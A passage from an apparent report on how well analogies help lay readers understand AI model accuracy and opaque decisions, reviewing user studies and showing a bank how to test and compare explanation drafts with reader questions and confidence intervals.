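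Participants' comments also suggest that readers may distrust or not know the thing an analogy refers to. One wrote "I usually don't trust the weather forecast 7 days out" and felt the same about the model. That reader's opinion of forecasts had replaced the figure of 75%. Some people knew nothing about French trains. Of the 57 who disliked their analogy, 14 thought the percentage was clear enough without it.

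In a follow-up study, 248 people saw all three analogies, with four loan decisions for each. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated their familiarity with French train punctuality at 1.70 and with the weather forecast at 5.08. They relied on the model about as much whichever analogy they saw. Since everyone saw analogies, the study can't show whether people would have done better without them.

For most audiences, "It is right about 75 times in 100" is therefore a safer way to explain accuracy. It doesn't depend on what they think of weather forecasters. If they need help deciding whether 75 is good, the more useful comparison is how often people get the same decisions right.

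### The experiment nobody seems to have run

In the two Delft studies, the skin-cancer analogies explained how strongly a feature supported the advice, and the loan analogies explained how often the model was right. Neither study tested an analogy for opacity. A person could fully understand both kinds of analogy without learning why nobody can give a complete list of reasons for a model's answer.

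A refused applicant has no advice to accept or reject, so a good explanation can't improve her reliance on it. A test would also have to use different measures, such as whether she understands why the bank can't say more and whether she still asks it to correct a mistake. No published experiment appears to compare what lay readers conclude from an analogy for an opaque decision with what others conclude from a plain explanation. The advice earlier in this report about plants, cakes and locked boxes therefore rests on theory and on research in other fields.

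The closest test is of broader descriptions of AI. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied 470 participants in four groups. Three groups each watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and the fourth watched no video. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as intention or memory. The average rating was 2.76 in the companion group and 2.40 in the other groups.

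A second experiment, with 604 people, found the same result and also tested behaviour. Participants answered factual questions with the help of a fictitious model. They gave the same answer as the model 74% to 77% of the time, whichever video they had seen. When the model's answer contradicted itself, people who had watched the machine video agreed with it 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all the groups. Half of the self-contradictory answers were correct, so rejecting them was not always an improvement.

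The companion video changed people's beliefs about a model's mind, but the human-sounding verbs that Hou and colleagues tested did not. The experiments also show that an analogy can change what people believe about AI without changing what they do, so a test should measure both.

### What research on risk adds

Medical researchers have tested analogies for longer, often ones that explain how large a risk is. Their results matter whenever someone explains a probability from an AI system, such as the chance that a flagged scan shows disease.

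Barilli, Savadori and Pighin (2010), in *From chance to choice*, tested a comparison that doctors often use, in which the patient imagines drawing a winning ball from a jar. Participants rated how likely an event seemed on a seven-point scale. According to He and colleagues' summary, the analogy lowered the average rating of a 1 in 100 chance from 3.5 to 2.5, and that of a 1 in 900 chance from 3.1 to 2.1. The larger chance is nine times the smaller one, but the ratings were 0.4 points apart with or without the analogy, so people found both chances less worrying but were no better at telling them apart.

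Giving people other numbers to compare can work better. In *Using Comparison Scenarios to Improve Prenatal Risk Communication*, Pighin, Savadori and Barilli (2013) told some participants only the risk of a chromosomal anomaly and gave others two numbers to compare it with. People clearly rated larger risks as more serious than smaller ones only when they had the comparison. It helped only those who were good with numbers, although the others arguably needed it more.

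More familiar sources seem to help a wider range of people. In another study summarised in the loan paper, Keller and colleagues showed people a chart of risk levels. Those with weak number skills could tell the levels apart only when the chart also gave each risk as a number of cigarettes smoked per day. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2013) used comparisons such as the effect of a flu vaccine on flu or a car alarm on theft. These improved people's answers to medical problems, but people with strong number skills benefited on the difficult problems and people with weak skills on the easy ones. An analogy may therefore help most when a problem is neither too hard for someone nor already obvious. That would fit the skin-cancer result, where many people could probably follow the plain statement without help.

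The Barilli experiment suggests a simple way to test any comparison meant to convey a size. An explainer can tell some readers that 30 of every 100 flagged scans show disease and tell others that 3 do, using the same comparison with both groups. If both groups are equally worried, the comparison has not conveyed the number.

### Feeling informed without learning anything

Asking customers whether they understood an explanation, as many companies do, can give a misleading result. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that people felt they understood an algorithm better when they merely believed they could look up an explanation. The researchers attribute this to a feeling of empowerment, and found that the false sense of understanding could lead people to rely on the algorithm without good reason.

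A refusal letter with a link labelled "How we made this decision" could therefore reassure an applicant who never opens it. The effect may also have contributed to the skin-cancer results, where people with a button for analogies were about twice as likely to call them helpful. They may have liked choosing when to see the analogies. Nobody in the study had a button that did nothing, so the results can't separate the two explanations.

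Ratings tend to rise when people read an explanation. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people gave higher ratings for understanding and trust when a language model's written explanation accompanied a chart about an AI decision. Such ratings can't show whether readers understood the decision correctly.

A school experiment shows that confidence and understanding can differ widely. In *Unlocking Scientific Concepts*, Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave students at a Chinese high school 20 questions on four science topics they had not studied. All 44 students in the analysis had textbook passages to refer to, and half also had analogies written by the language model GPT-4o. The analogy group scored better in biology but not in physics, and was more confident in both. Within each group, students' confidence on a topic was almost unrelated to how many answers they got right.

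On one question about the immune system, the share of correct answers was 27 percentage points lower in the analogy group, a difference of six students out of 22. The textbook explained that some cells recognise an invader and others release antibodies against it. The analogy left out the recognition step, and some students concluded that the antibody-releasing cells do both. Two of the four students interviewed from this group said they read the analogy first and did not go back to the textbook if the answer seemed clear. Six students is a small number, but their wrong answers match the step the analogy left out, and asking students about their confidence would not have revealed the misunderstanding.

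### Four questions for readers

A better test asks readers to use what they have learned. Suppose a bank wants to explain why savings have no fixed value in its twenty-factor model, and writes this draft:

> The answers in your application work like ingredients in a cake. Once the cake is baked, nobody can say how much of the taste comes from the eggs. This is only an analogy.

The bank can give the draft to people who resemble its applicants and ask four questions:

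| What the question tests | Question | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can they restate the point? | Without mentioning cakes, why can't the bank say how many points savings are worth? | Their effect depends on the other answers |
| Can they apply it to a new case? | Savings would have helped one applicant a lot. Would they help every applicant as much? | Not necessarily |
| What would they do next? | You see that the bank has recorded a missed payment by mistake. What would you do? | Ask the bank to correct it and run the application again |
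| Do they reject the false inference? | True or false: once the model has given a result, the bank can't correct a mistake in your application. | False |

The true-or-false question comes last because it might prompt people to ask for a correction. Adding a true statement or two also helps, since some people mark everything false. Readers should keep the letter in front of them, as they would at home. The bank should decide what counts as a good answer before it sees any, and the person who marks the answers should not know which version each reader had.

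The first question forbids mentioning cakes because someone can repeat the comparison without understanding it. "You can't taste the eggs separately" is only about baking, while "It depends on what else I put on the form" shows that the reader has applied the comparison to the loan.

The same questions work for other audiences. A hospital that compares its scan program to a smoke alarm could ask a patient what a flag means, what it would mean for someone else, whether she can ignore it if the program is often wrong, and what she would do if she got one. For people who must decide whether to follow a system's advice, the test should also have them judge a mix of right and wrong recommendations, as in the exam study.

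Even a handful of readers can reveal a serious fault. If 30% of all readers would draw a particular false inference, the chance that at least one of five randomly chosen readers draws it is about 83% (1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>). With ten readers, the chance rises to about 97%. Rarer mistakes are easier to miss, and five readers have only about a 23% chance of revealing one that 5% of readers would make.

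### Revising a draft that fails

Suppose five of the first eight readers think the bank can't correct a mistake. (All the test results from here on are invented.) Before changing anything, the bank should ask them why they think so. If they answer that nobody can unbake a cake, the analogy caused the problem. If they answer that banks never change their minds, a different analogy won't help, but giving them the name and phone number of the person who can correct the file might.

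The draft's warning that an application isn't really a cake doesn't help because it doesn't address the wrong conclusion. The draft also never explains why nobody can say how much the eggs contribute, so some readers answer the first question by guessing that the bank has a secret recipe.

The revised version gives the reason first and corrects the false inference directly:

> The effect of each answer depends on the others, just as the effect of eggs in a cake depends on the flour. So savings aren't worth a fixed number of points. Unlike a baked cake, your result can change. If an answer is wrong, we can correct it and run your application again.

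The bank should also write a version without the cake:

> The effect of each answer depends on the others, so savings have no fixed value in points. If an answer is wrong, we can correct it and run your application again.

The test needs this plain version because the revised draft improves on the first in several ways, including a clearer reason and a promise to correct mistakes. If the revised draft does better, the cake analogy may not have contributed. In the skin-cancer study, one group read the same statement without analogies, and only that comparison could show that the analogies added nothing.

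### Comparing the versions

The bank now recruits 120 new readers and assigns 40 of them at random to each version. It can't reuse the first eight, who have already seen the questions. The numbers of good answers are:

| | First draft | Revised draft | Plain version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restated the point | 14 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Applied it to a new case | 17 of 40 | 29 of 40 | 25 of 40 |
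| Named a useful next step | 15 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 33 of 40 |
| Rejected the false inference | 16 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 34 of 40 |

With the revised draft, 28 of 40 readers (70%) reject the false inference, compared with 16 of 40 (40%) with the first draft. The difference is 30 percentage points, but another 80 readers would probably give a somewhat different result. A 95% confidence interval shows how much chance could matter:

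1. For each version, multiply the share of readers who passed by the share who failed, and divide by the number of readers. This gives 0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 40 = 0.00525 for the revised draft and 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 40 = 0.006 for the first.
2. Add the two results and take the square root, which gives about 0.106. This is the standard error, a measure of how much the difference would typically vary from one trial to another.
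3. Multiply the standard error by 1.96, which gives about 0.21.
4. Subtract this from the difference of 0.30 and add it to the difference. The interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.51, or 9 to 51 percentage points.

If the bank repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true difference. The revised draft is very probably better than the first, but the improvement could be modest or very large. With ten readers per version and the same percentages, the interval would run from roughly −12 to 72 points, so the bank could not tell which draft was better. With 160 readers per version, it would run from about 20 to 40 points.

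The revised draft still leaves 12 of 40 readers believing that the bank can't correct a mistake. If the same share held among 10,000 refused applicants, 3,000 of them would wrongly rule out a correction that could get them a loan.

The revised draft is harder to compare with the plain version. More readers of the plain version rejected the false inference (34 compared with 28), while more readers of the revised draft could restate the point (31 compared with 24). Neither difference is conclusive, since both intervals include zero (about −3 to 33 points and about −2 to 37 points). The cake analogy may help people understand the model but also make them more likely to think the result is final.

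The bank could test more readers, but it can also consider which mistake would harm them more. An applicant who doesn't report an error may lose a loan, while one who never understands why savings have no fixed value loses little. On these figures, the bank should send the plain version, and staff can use the cake analogy if someone asks why savings don't always count the same. A newspaper explaining the model to readers who have no application to correct could reasonably choose the revised draft.

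If the bank tries many drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, part of that score will probably be luck. Before sending the letter to thousands of applicants, the bank should test the winning draft again on people who have not seen any of the others.
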